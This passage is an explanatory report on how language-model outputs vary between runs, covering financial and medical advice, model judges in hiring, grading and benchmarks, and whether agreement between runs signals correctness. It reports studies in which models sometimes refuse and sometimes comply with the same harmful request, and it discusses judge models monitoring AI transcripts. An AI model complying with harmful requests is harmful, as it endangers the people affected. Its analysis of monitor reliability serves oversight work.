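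Requiring all 12 answers to match is a strict test, as it is with repeated runs. The annotators' results have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, so two templates disagreed about 19% as often as they would by chance. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, chance disagreement can't exceed 50%, so the actual rate was at most about 9.5%. This rate is modest, but it excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.

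Patients usually get advice as free text, so the objection also needs to be tested on free-text answers. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials along with a patient's question. Each question came in a positive and a negative version, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". A model judge classified each answer by whether it described the treatment's effect as higher, lower, the same or uncertain, so differences in the answers' wording alone didn't matter.

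Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while answers to a positive and a negative version agreed 72.0% of the time. Wording still had an effect under flexible scoring, but it was small compared with the variation between reruns. Of the 28% disagreement between versions, nearly 24 points would have appeared even if the question hadn't changed. Errors by the judge may account for part of both figures. The gap between the two agreement rates grew to almost 8 points in conversations where the scripted patient kept pressing the same view. Using plain rather than technical language made no significant difference.

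Scoring free text can also create differences that aren't in the advice. In Żatuchin's study of brands, the sentiment classifier rated 36% of the English answers as negative, compared with less than 1% of answers in the other seven languages, which makes the apparent effect of language doubtful. Anyone who compares free-text answers across languages or styles therefore has to check the scorer too.

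### One client, two answers about risk

Numerical advice avoids most scoring problems. In the October 2026 audit *Same Person, Different Advice*, Soovadeep Bakshi and three colleagues asked models to reply with a single number, the share of a client's financial assets to hold in stocks. Only four of about 77,000 replies were unreadable.

The audit changed one fact, the client's stated willingness to take risk. This is clearly relevant, but people don't state it consistently. In the US Survey of Consumer Finances, respondents in 2007 and 2009 chose one of four statements, ranging from taking no financial risks to taking substantial ones. Among 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different statement the second time. Some had probably changed their minds after the 2008 financial crisis, but the average answer barely moved, so there was no general shift toward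 caution.

Bakshi and colleagues selected 800 of these households and wrote two profiles of each. Both profiles gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, but one included the person's 2007 answer about risk and the other included the 2009 answer. Seven models advised on both profiles in separate sessions. For the first 200 households, the researchers also sent each prompt twice as a control.

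| Model | Average shift, all 800 households | Shift where the answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The figures are percentage points of the recommended stock share. For a client with $37,000 in financial assets, a shift of 24 to 35 points means moving about $9,000 to $13,000 into or out of stocks.

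A tester who only repeated the prompt would have concluded that this advice was stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have looked the most stable, with an average difference of 0.6 points between runs, but its advice shifted the most when the client chose a different statement. Repeating the prompt can't reveal this shift because every run starts from the same client answer. The client can't see it either, since she receives one precise number and doesn't know what she would have been told on another day.

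The result held when the researchers reworded the prompt for 100 households in three ways: telling the model to act in the client's best interest, letting the client describe herself in the first person, or asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. Changing the risk answer still moved the advice by 11.8 to 20.5 points on average, and no rewording altered a model's average shift by more than 2.5 points. These averages don't show how much rewording alone changes one household's recommendation.

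The result does not depend on the financial crisis either. In a second sample, 171 people in Switzerland and Germany rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart. The changes in their ratings moved the advice by 11 to 18 points on average.

Advice was least stable for younger clients, shifting by an average of 20.4 points for those under 40, compared with 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models limited the stock holdings they recommended to older clients, whatever those clients said about risk.

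### How far should the advice have moved?

Some movement is right, because a client who becomes more cautious should get more cautious advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, which treats a stated answer as a true attitude plus random noise. An adviser can then combine what the client said with what the other facts predict:

estimated attitude = predicted answer + λ × (stated answer − predicted answer)

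λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, measured by the correlation of 0.47 between the 2007 and 2009 answers. R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other facts predict, which was 0.21, so λ is 0.26 / 0.79, or 0.33.

Suppose the statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk) and the facts predict a 2. If the client chooses 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33. A model that recommends 27 points more in stocks for each level should then raise its recommendation by only 9 points.

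This calculation requires knowing how strongly each model thinks a client's true attitude should affect the portfolio. The researchers estimated this by telling the models that answers to the risk question are very reliable. In theory, the models should respond to the answer only 33% as strongly without this note as with it. Five models responded almost exactly as strongly without it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it would have if they had discounted the answer properly.

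These ratios depend on the assumption that a model's response to the note reveals its true view, but a model might ignore the note or take it as an instruction to give the answer extra weight. The calculation also treats every change between 2007 and 2009 as noise. If the true reliability were 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would move about the right amount. The large shifts were measured directly, but the claim that they are excessive is less certain.

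Human advisers also rely on stated risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Rumpf and co-authors in which a language model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as professional and lay advisers did.

### Three attempts to steady the advice

The simplest remedy was a note telling the model that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement when asked again. It reduced the average shift by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the models relied more on age instead and moved everyone toward a middling portfolio. With the note, they told clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. If those clients meant what they said, the steadier advice went against their wishes.

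The researchers also gave the models the Swiss and German participants' answers to three more questions, about how likely they would be to buy a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. This reduced the shifts by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but for most models it reduced the differences between clients about as much, so the models did not clearly get better at distinguishing between clients. The advice also became more cautious, with the average recommended stock share falling by 6 to 12 points.

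The third remedy was to ask the client. In a scripted test with 200 of the US households, the model saw the client's earlier answer and a new one, one level away. The adviser asked which statement was right now, and whether the difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. The client replied either that she had picked the wrong statement, in which case the advice should have stayed the same, or that she had changed her mind, in which case it should have moved.

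| | Shift when the new answer was a mistake | Shift when the change was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| With the note about unreliable answers | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After the clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The figures are averages over the seven models, in percentage points. The note cut both shifts by about half because it gave the models no way to tell a mistake from a change of mind. Asking the question removed nearly all of the unwanted shift and kept the wanted one. Putting the question and the client's reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the improvement came from the information rather than the conversation.

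This test was a best case because the researchers supplied the question and wrote clear replies. A real chatbot may not ask, and a real client may not know whether she has changed her mind. The test also relied on an earlier answer on file. A new client has none, so the adviser would have no sign that her answer might have been different on another day.

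## When the model is the evaluator

A doctor or an investor can ignore a model's advice, but a model judge's verdict often goes straight into a rule that determines who passes an exam, who gets an interview or which AI system a company releases. The person who acts on the verdicts usually sees only one run per case.

### From a rubric to a decision

The prompt for a model judge usually contains the work to be judged, the task it responds to and a rubric (a list of criteria). *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six forms of output for screening job applicants: a pass or fail, a grade on a short scale, a numerical score, a separate rating for each qualification, a choice between two applicants, and a ranking of several. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. Choices between two applicants depended on which one came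 first in the prompt.

A fixed rule then turns the output into a decision. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a hiring system in which the judge rates each CV on seven criteria, such as required skills and seniority, and a formula combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. CVs above a threshold count as "fit", and the five with the highest scores for each job form the shortlist.

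Some grading rules magnify small inconsistencies. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, passes a submission only if it meets every relevant item in the rubric. Suppose there are ten items and, for a good submission, a judge marks each one as met in 98% of runs, independently of the others. The submission would pass in only 82% of runs, and two runs would disagree about it 30% of the time. The benchmark's designers had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times, partly to choose a default judge.

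### Why noise does most damage near a cut-off

Suppose a judge's scores for one case have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and average 2 points above the pass mark. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single run fails the case when its score is more than 0.4 standard deviations below the average, which happens about 34% of the time. The mean of four runs has a standard deviation of 5/√4, or 2.5 points, so it falls below the pass mark about 21% of the time. With the same variation between runs, a case that averages 15 points above the mark fails only about once in 700 single runs.

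Real verdicts show the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for preset options instead of writing text. When Jev made the same set of rubric judgments five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. For each of those verdicts, the average probability that the work met the criterion was between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the cut-off of 0.5.

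Even when scores correlate highly between runs, borderline cases can pass on one run and fail on another. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), researchers had an AI grade each participant's work ten times, and the scores from different runs correlated at 0.981 to 0.986. If such scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across participants, the run-to-run standard deviation would be about 2 points. That is small enough for comparing groups, as the experiment did, but someone whose average was 1 point above a pass mark would fail on about 30% of runs.

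The best recent evidence on cut-offs comes from hiring. Ul Haq's team had four models each score 572 CVs from 11 occupations seven times. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol and two decision models, Jev and Laya. The last column of the table compares each run's shortlist with the five CVs that scored highest on average over all seven runs.

| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score | Labels that differed from the CV's usual one | Usual top five missing from a run's shortlist |
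|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| Jev | 0.5 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

On average, Luna left out about one and a half of the usual top five applicants in each run. A company that checked only the "fit" labels would have missed most of this instability. An applicant's place on the shortlist depends on the other applicants' scores as well as her own, and the two GPT models often produced ties at the cut-off because their scores were coarse.

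This noise can also hide discrimination. Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a line stating gender, ethnicity or origin to the CVs and counted how many top-five candidates dropped out. With Luna, the edits displaced between 24.5% and 50.0% of them, but reruns without edits displaced 29.6%. With Sol, the edits displaced fewer candidates than reruns did. Neither model's average scores shifted significantly, which could mean that the models were fair or that the noise was too large for the test to detect a small bias. Jev was steady enough for the researchers to detect average shifts of about a tenth of a point. An auditor who compares one run of each version could mistake noise for bias, so *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) counts changed verdicts only to the extent that they exceed the judge's rate of change on identical reruns.

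### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each, on three tasks. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with the original article. In SummEval, it rates summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In MT-Bench, it picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie. The table shows how well runs of the same judge agreed on SummaC and MT-Bench, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8.

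| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges agreed well with themselves across runs on coherence and consistency, but all three judges were unreliable on fluency. Even Qwen, the most reliable judge on MT-Bench, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations, so two runs picked at random would disagree at least 26% of the time. Human raters also found these comparisons hard, with an alpha of 0.48 between different people. The dataset had no repeated ratings by the same person, so Haldar and Hockenmaier couldn't tell whether people are more consistent with themselves than the models are.

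*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found far fewer contradictions. Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers from ten models with answers from a fixed baseline model, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. Two runs disagreed on about 5% of comparisons. Haldar and Hockenmaier used random sampling and smaller judges, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that Ayyagari's baselines were 2023 versions of GPT-4, which probably made many comparisons lopsided.

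The 5% came from the 12% to 14% of comparisons whose verdict changed at least once in ten runs. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Judges also differed greatly. In one test set, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 0.13% of the comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5.2%.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar concentration with two older OpenAI judges and 50 repeats per question. An average of 2.9% of runs differed from the most common verdict on 14 of the 29 questions, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. These figures overstate the variation from rerunning alone, because Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers between repeats and at least one of the judges favored whichever came first.

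How consistently a model marks student work depends on the type of question. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature 0. The model's marks for structured questions barely changed between runs, but only about 10% of essays, marked out of 20, got the same mark every time. A school that tested the model only on structured questions would learn little about how it marks essays.

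Peer review of scientific papers is a natural comparison because human reviewers are known to disagree. *APRES* (2026) cites an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference in which two committees reached opposite decisions on 23% of the papers they both reviewed. It reports that two runs of one model can be significantly more consistent than the two committees were. But two committees are comparable to two different models rather than to two runs of the same model.

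The judge's design also affects how much its scores vary. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a simple prompt's score for a manuscript varied by 2.8 points between identical runs, compared with 0.7 for AIPR, a system built for the task. But AIPR's scores also cluster near the acceptance level, so it may be steadier partly because it uses less of the scale. Its 0.7-point variation is small only if its scores for different papers differ by much more.

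### Unstable verdicts, steady averages

Suppose two runs of a judge disagree on 25 of 500 verdicts about a model, or 5%. These changes mostly cancel out in the model's overall win rate, as they did in the German voting study. The noise variance of a single win-or-lose verdict is half the disagreement rate, or 0.025. Rerun noise therefore gives the overall win rate a standard deviation of √(0.025 / 500), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the model leads a rival by 10 points, rerunning the judge will almost never change which one is ahead.

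Ayyagari's results fit this calculation. With Gemini as the judge, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten reruns, but two nearly tied Meta models swapped places in four of the ten. Each boundary between neighboring ranks is another cut-off, so a ranking can be unstable even when the judge rarely changes its verdicts. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only 0.13% of verdicts changed, but the top five differed in at least 36% of pairs of reruns because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

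*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a German public-sector benchmark that ranks 39 models on tasks such as summarizing official documents. The judge, GPT-4o Mini, runs at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. To test its stability, the researchers had it score 200 answers per task ten times on measures such as factual correctness. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

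A single answer's score had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05. Averaging 200 answers divides this by about 14, which gives intervals about 0.01 to 0.015 wide. But the 39 models' overall scores for answering questions ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, so neighboring models were less than 0.006 apart on average. Even narrow intervals can therefore cover several ranks, and Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

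Rerunning the judge wouldn't fix most of this. When the researchers also accounted for the limited number of questions, the top model for answering questions was statistically tied with 15 others. In one of Ayyagari's test sets, with 500 prompts, Gemini's results could not separate six of the nine pairs of models ranked next to each other. Ayyagari calculated that a judge with no rerun noise would also have left six pairs unresolved, because a different sample of prompts could have reversed their order.

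A steady average is useful to someone choosing between models, but it doesn't help a student or a job applicant, who gets only one verdict. An error in someone else's favor doesn't make up for being wrongly rejected.

### Consistent and wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested whether consistent judges are also accurate. Nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and two small models scored each answer three times with the same rubric. The people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, so their average score is a solid reference.

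| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average excess over human scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was the less accurate one. Both judges are small and old, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. But stronger models can also be consistent without being accurate. In the physics study, DeepSeek's essay rankings from different runs correlated at about 0.85 with each other but only about 0.1 with the human ranking. In the hiring study, Laya gave exactly the same output every time, but it scored a suitable CV above an unsuitable one only 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

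A judge like this can make an overseer more confident in a wrong decision. If the pass mark is 60 and people would give an answer 45, a Llama score that is 23 points too high would be 68, and the answer would pass every time the overseer checked. A noisier judge would sometimes fail the answer, which might prompt her to look at it. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct the average but not the ranking, since Llama's scores account for only about 8% of the variation in the human scores.

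A second judge can reveal some of these errors. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of these expectations held in all ten reruns, but only 8 held in every rerun by every judge that evaluated them. In the German benchmark, scores from three different judges varied two to four times as much as repeated scores from one judge. But judges can share errors. The scores from Tiwari's two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either did with the human scores.

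Comparing the model's scores with human scores for the same work is the more reliable check. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose essay scores correlated equally well with human ones could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Between 30 and 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that such a sample can correct. Scores also shifted by up to 13% of the scale when a newer version of a model replaced the old one. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts in the study, so an overseer can repeat this check with little effort whenever the provider updates the model.

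### What one verdict justifies

How much one verdict should change an overseer's mind depends on how common the problem is. Suppose she monitors 1,000 transcripts of an AI system's work, 10 of them dangerous. Her judge model flags a dangerous transcript in 90% of runs and a safe one in 2%. One pass produces about 29 flags, 9 of them correct. A flagged transcript therefore has a 31% chance of being dangerous, which is a good reason to read it but not to shut down the system. An unflagged transcript has about a 1 in 970 chance of being dangerous, down from 1 in 100 before the check. That may be acceptable for routine work, but not where one missed case could be catastrophic.

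She could rerun the 29 flagged transcripts and keep only those the judge flags again. If every safe transcript has the same independent 2% chance of a false alarm, almost all the false alarms disappear, and about 95% of the remaining flags are correct. But if the same 20 safe transcripts trigger the judge every time, perhaps because they quote a textbook on explosives, the second run removes none of the false alarms, and only 29% of the remaining flags are correct. She has to read some of the transcripts to find out which is happening.

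Requiring two flags also increases the number of dangerous transcripts missed, on average, from one of the ten to almost two. Rerunning only the flagged transcripts cannot recover any that the judge missed on the first pass.

In safety tests, the model being tested varies between runs, as does the judge. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected about 70,000 responses to harmful requests from four small models under different seeds and temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests led to a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again.

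The paper recommends at least three samples per request. That may be enough to establish what a model usually does, but not to rule out occasional failures. A model that complies with a dangerous request in one run out of ten will refuse three times in a row 73% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate that high at 95% confidence takes 29 refusals in a row, and the result still depends on the judge having classified those responses correctly.

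### Rerunning only the unwelcome verdicts

People rarely question a result they like. A student appeals a low mark but not a generous one, and a developer who expects a model to pass a safety test may look for a glitch when it fails. Rerunning only the failed evaluations and accepting the first pass makes it more likely that weak work or an unsafe model will pass by chance.

The table shows how often a case passes under three policies, depending on its average score. It uses the earlier judge, whose scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points.

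| Average score | One run | Up to three reruns after a fail, stopping at the first pass | Mean of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points above the mark | 66% | 99% | 79% |
| 2 points below | 34% | 82% | 21% |
| 5 points below | 16% | 50% | 2% |

Retrying failures helps cases that deserve to pass, but it also passes most cases that are slightly below the mark and half of those that are 5 points below. Averaging four runs uses at least as many calls, but it makes deserving cases more likely to pass and undeserving ones more likely to fail. Rerunning only the passes until one fails is just as distorting as retrying failures, since a case 2 points above the mark would pass all four runs only 18% of the time.

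Appeals have a similar effect on marks. If every student requests a second run and keeps the better result, the average mark rises by 0.56 standard deviations, or 2.8 points with this judge, although nobody's work has improved. If only some students appeal, they gain an advantage over those who don't. Averaging the two runs would remove the upward bias and still give some relief to a student with an unlucky first mark.

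A fair rule for reruns has to be set before anyone sees the verdicts, and it has to treat scores on both sides of the cut-off alike. For example, an overseer could take three more runs whenever the first score is within 5 points of the cut-off, then use the mean of all four. A case that averages 2 points above the cut-off would fail about 23% of the time, compared with 21% if every case got four runs, and would need about three runs on average. A case that averages 15 points above would rarely need a second run, so the rule avoids most of the extra runs when few cases are close. Even many runs may not settle the closest cases. Yagubyan found that a majority vote of 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average, but on the harder questions even 50 runs weren't enough to reach that level. Such cases are better sent to a person.

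Treating the two sides differently can be reasonable when one error is much worse than the other. For example, a laboratory might block a release if any of five runs finds a serious danger. This standard is stricter, but the laboratory chooses it openly and can work out in advance how many safe models it would block. The bias comes from seeing the result before deciding whether to rerun, and then reporting only the final run.

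Rerunning an evaluation because of a technical fault is legitimate, as long as the decision doesn't depend on which way the verdict went. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, for example, about 24% of Gemini's outputs contained no readable verdict because the explanation ran into the length limit. An overseer who suspects a fault in a run that returned a fail can check whether she would have discarded a pass with the same fault.

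## What agreement between runs says about correctness

If a doctor asks about the ulcer patient five times and the model answers "restart" every time, that is good evidence that "restart" is the model's usual answer. The agreement supports restarting only if the model repeats its right answers more reliably than its wrong ones.

Suppose a model's usual answer is right on 80 of 100 questions, and that all five runs agree on 72 of those 80 and on 8 of the other 20. A unanimous answer is then right in 72 cases out of 80, or 90%. In general,

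odds of being right after unanimity = odds before × (share of right answers that are unanimous / share of wrong answers that are unanimous)

Here the odds that the answer is right rise from 4:1 to 9:1, because 4 × (0.9 / 0.4) = 9. If the model were also unanimous on 18 of the 20 wrong answers, the ratio in parentheses would be 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and a unanimous answer would be no more likely to be right than any other.

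A model's most common answer across repeated runs can still be wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, GPT-5 answered 1,037 law school admission questions five times each, and its first answer was wrong on 28 of them. On 18 of the 28, the most common answer was right, so asking again would have exposed the error. On the other 10, the most common answer was also wrong, and the models in this study typically repeated such errors in all five runs.

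The runs disagreed on about 75 questions. A first answer was therefore wrong at least 24% of the time when the runs disagreed and at most about 1% of the time when they agreed, which makes agreement a very useful check on a single answer. But agreement was almost no help in judging whether the most common answer was right, because that answer was right on 99% of all the questions and on about 99% of those where every run agreed.

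### Semantic entropy

Comparing runs is harder with free text than with multiple-choice answers because someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) automated this step in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D.

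The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. (It also answers once at temperature 0.1, and this is the answer whose correctness the researchers check.)
2. A second model sorts the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each logically implies the other, given the question.
3. A formula computes the entropy of the groups instead of the exact wordings.

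The formula is the same as for the entropy of recommendations, with each group's probability in place of a recommendation's share. The full version computes these probabilities from token probabilities. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of runs in each group. Suppose ten answers about sotorasib, invented for this example, are all worded differently but name only three targets:

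| Target named | Runs | Share | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 bits |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 bits |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 bits |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.30 bits |

Without the grouping, ten different sentences would have an entropy of 3.32 bits even if they all named the same target. With it, ten answers naming KRAS G12C have an entropy of 0, and so do ten answers naming KRAS G12D, which is the wrong target.

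The grouping can also go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. Medical advice would cause a similar problem. The method would separate "wait four days" from "wait", because the second doesn't imply the first, even if the doctor only wanted to know whether to restart today.

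### How well agreement separates right from wrong

Researchers usually test such scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. Those models date from 2023 or earlier.

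Results on newer models vary widely. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), semantic entropy scored between 0.56 and 0.88 on Qwen and Gemma models, depending mainly on the question set. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested Gemini on questions involving audio and video. Semantic entropy scored only 0.59, about the same as counting matching answers, which did worse than chance on the audio questions. Shyr and colleagues also found that repeatability mostly failed to distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones.

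Agreement is a much better sign of correctness on mathematics. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times per problem. Agreement scored 0.92 to 0.96 on a large set of mathematics problems and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other sets, two of them multiple-choice.

Lucky guesses limit how well any score can separate right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and its output doesn't reveal that it guessed. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of one set of science questions correctly. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random, it knew (0.386 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 18.1%, of the answers. On that assumption, more than half of its correct answers were lucky, and Althoubi calculates that no score could have exceeded 0.735. Agreement scored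 0.605, which is poor but better than it looks without that limit.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers. Someone deciding whether to act also needs to know how often high-agreement answers are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. Participants in a university course ran versions of GPT-4.1 50 times per question, and Ding ran three Claude models ten times on each of 48 questions. This table counts a question as answered correctly if the most common answer matched the key.

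| Model | Right on all questions | Right when at least 80% of runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |

High agreement was real evidence of a correct answer from Sonnet but almost none from GPT-4.1, which reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions and was still wrong on nearly half of those. In both families, the largest model was the most consistent but not the most accurate. Some answer keys may be wrong, which would exaggerate the error rates. The course participants also didn't record exact model versions, but when Ding repeated part of the test with dated versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini, with the same accuracy. Newer models have replaced all four, so a user would need similar figures for the model she uses.

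Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options, an effect that fifty reruns in one fixed order can't reveal. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions.

A small number of runs can overstate agreement. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing the most common answer from one batch of runs and measuring its share in a new batch. With five runs of a model evenly split between two answers, for example, that share averages 69% in the first batch but the true 50% in the new one. A large drop between batches is therefore a sign that the model is closely split. In the paper's tests on five commercial models, shares measured this way matched accuracy better than the models' stated confidence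 did in most cases.

### Errors that repeat in every run

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 more runs all give an answer with the same meaning. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Asking again can therefore expose a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

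Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary, so the wrong answers look at least as safe as the right ones. Other methods also got worse, which is more surprising. One was a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize errors from the model's internal activity. On science questions answered by a Llama model, its AUROC fell from 0.92 for inconsistent errors to 0.79 for self-consistent ones.

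How common these errors are depends on the model and the questions. On 28% of the science questions in Ding's study, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same wrong answer for every participant who tried the question. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, pairs each question with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get one version wrong when it got the other wrong as when it got the other right. For other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 10.7.

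The ratio alone can't support the benchmark designers' conclusion that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. If a model is wrong 10% of the time on each version, a ratio of 6.8 means that only 43% of its errors recur. Some errors would also recur if the model guessed on hard questions and answered easy ones correctly. The ratio does show that errors cluster on particular questions, so agreement between two runs is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

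Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested this on Qwen3 models, each of which can answer with or without written reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% of the time with it. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time.

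But reasoning also reduced errors. On average, the share of problems that fewer than half of the runs got right fell from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but asking again is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

Inconsistent errors at least give some warning, because conflicting answers might prompt someone to check. But *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out that errors that change with the prompt can also confuse people, erode their trust and let them pick whichever answer suits them. Persistent errors, which often come from misconceptions in the training data, don't give that warning. Users also can't find a model's weak spots by looking for inconsistency across related questions. In medical tests reported by *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model's consistency in applying a concept did not predict whether it made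 mistakes on that concept.

### Asking a different model

If a model repeats a mistake across runs, a different model might not share it. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

The researchers used this difference to build a better detector. They had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined the two probes' scores:

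error score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model

The weight λ comes from a separate set of questions with known answers. On science questions, the combined score raised the AUROC for detecting the Llama model's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Larger second models from a different family helped most. The method needs only one reading by the second model, but also access to both models' internals. Someone using two commercial chatbots can therefore only compare their answers.

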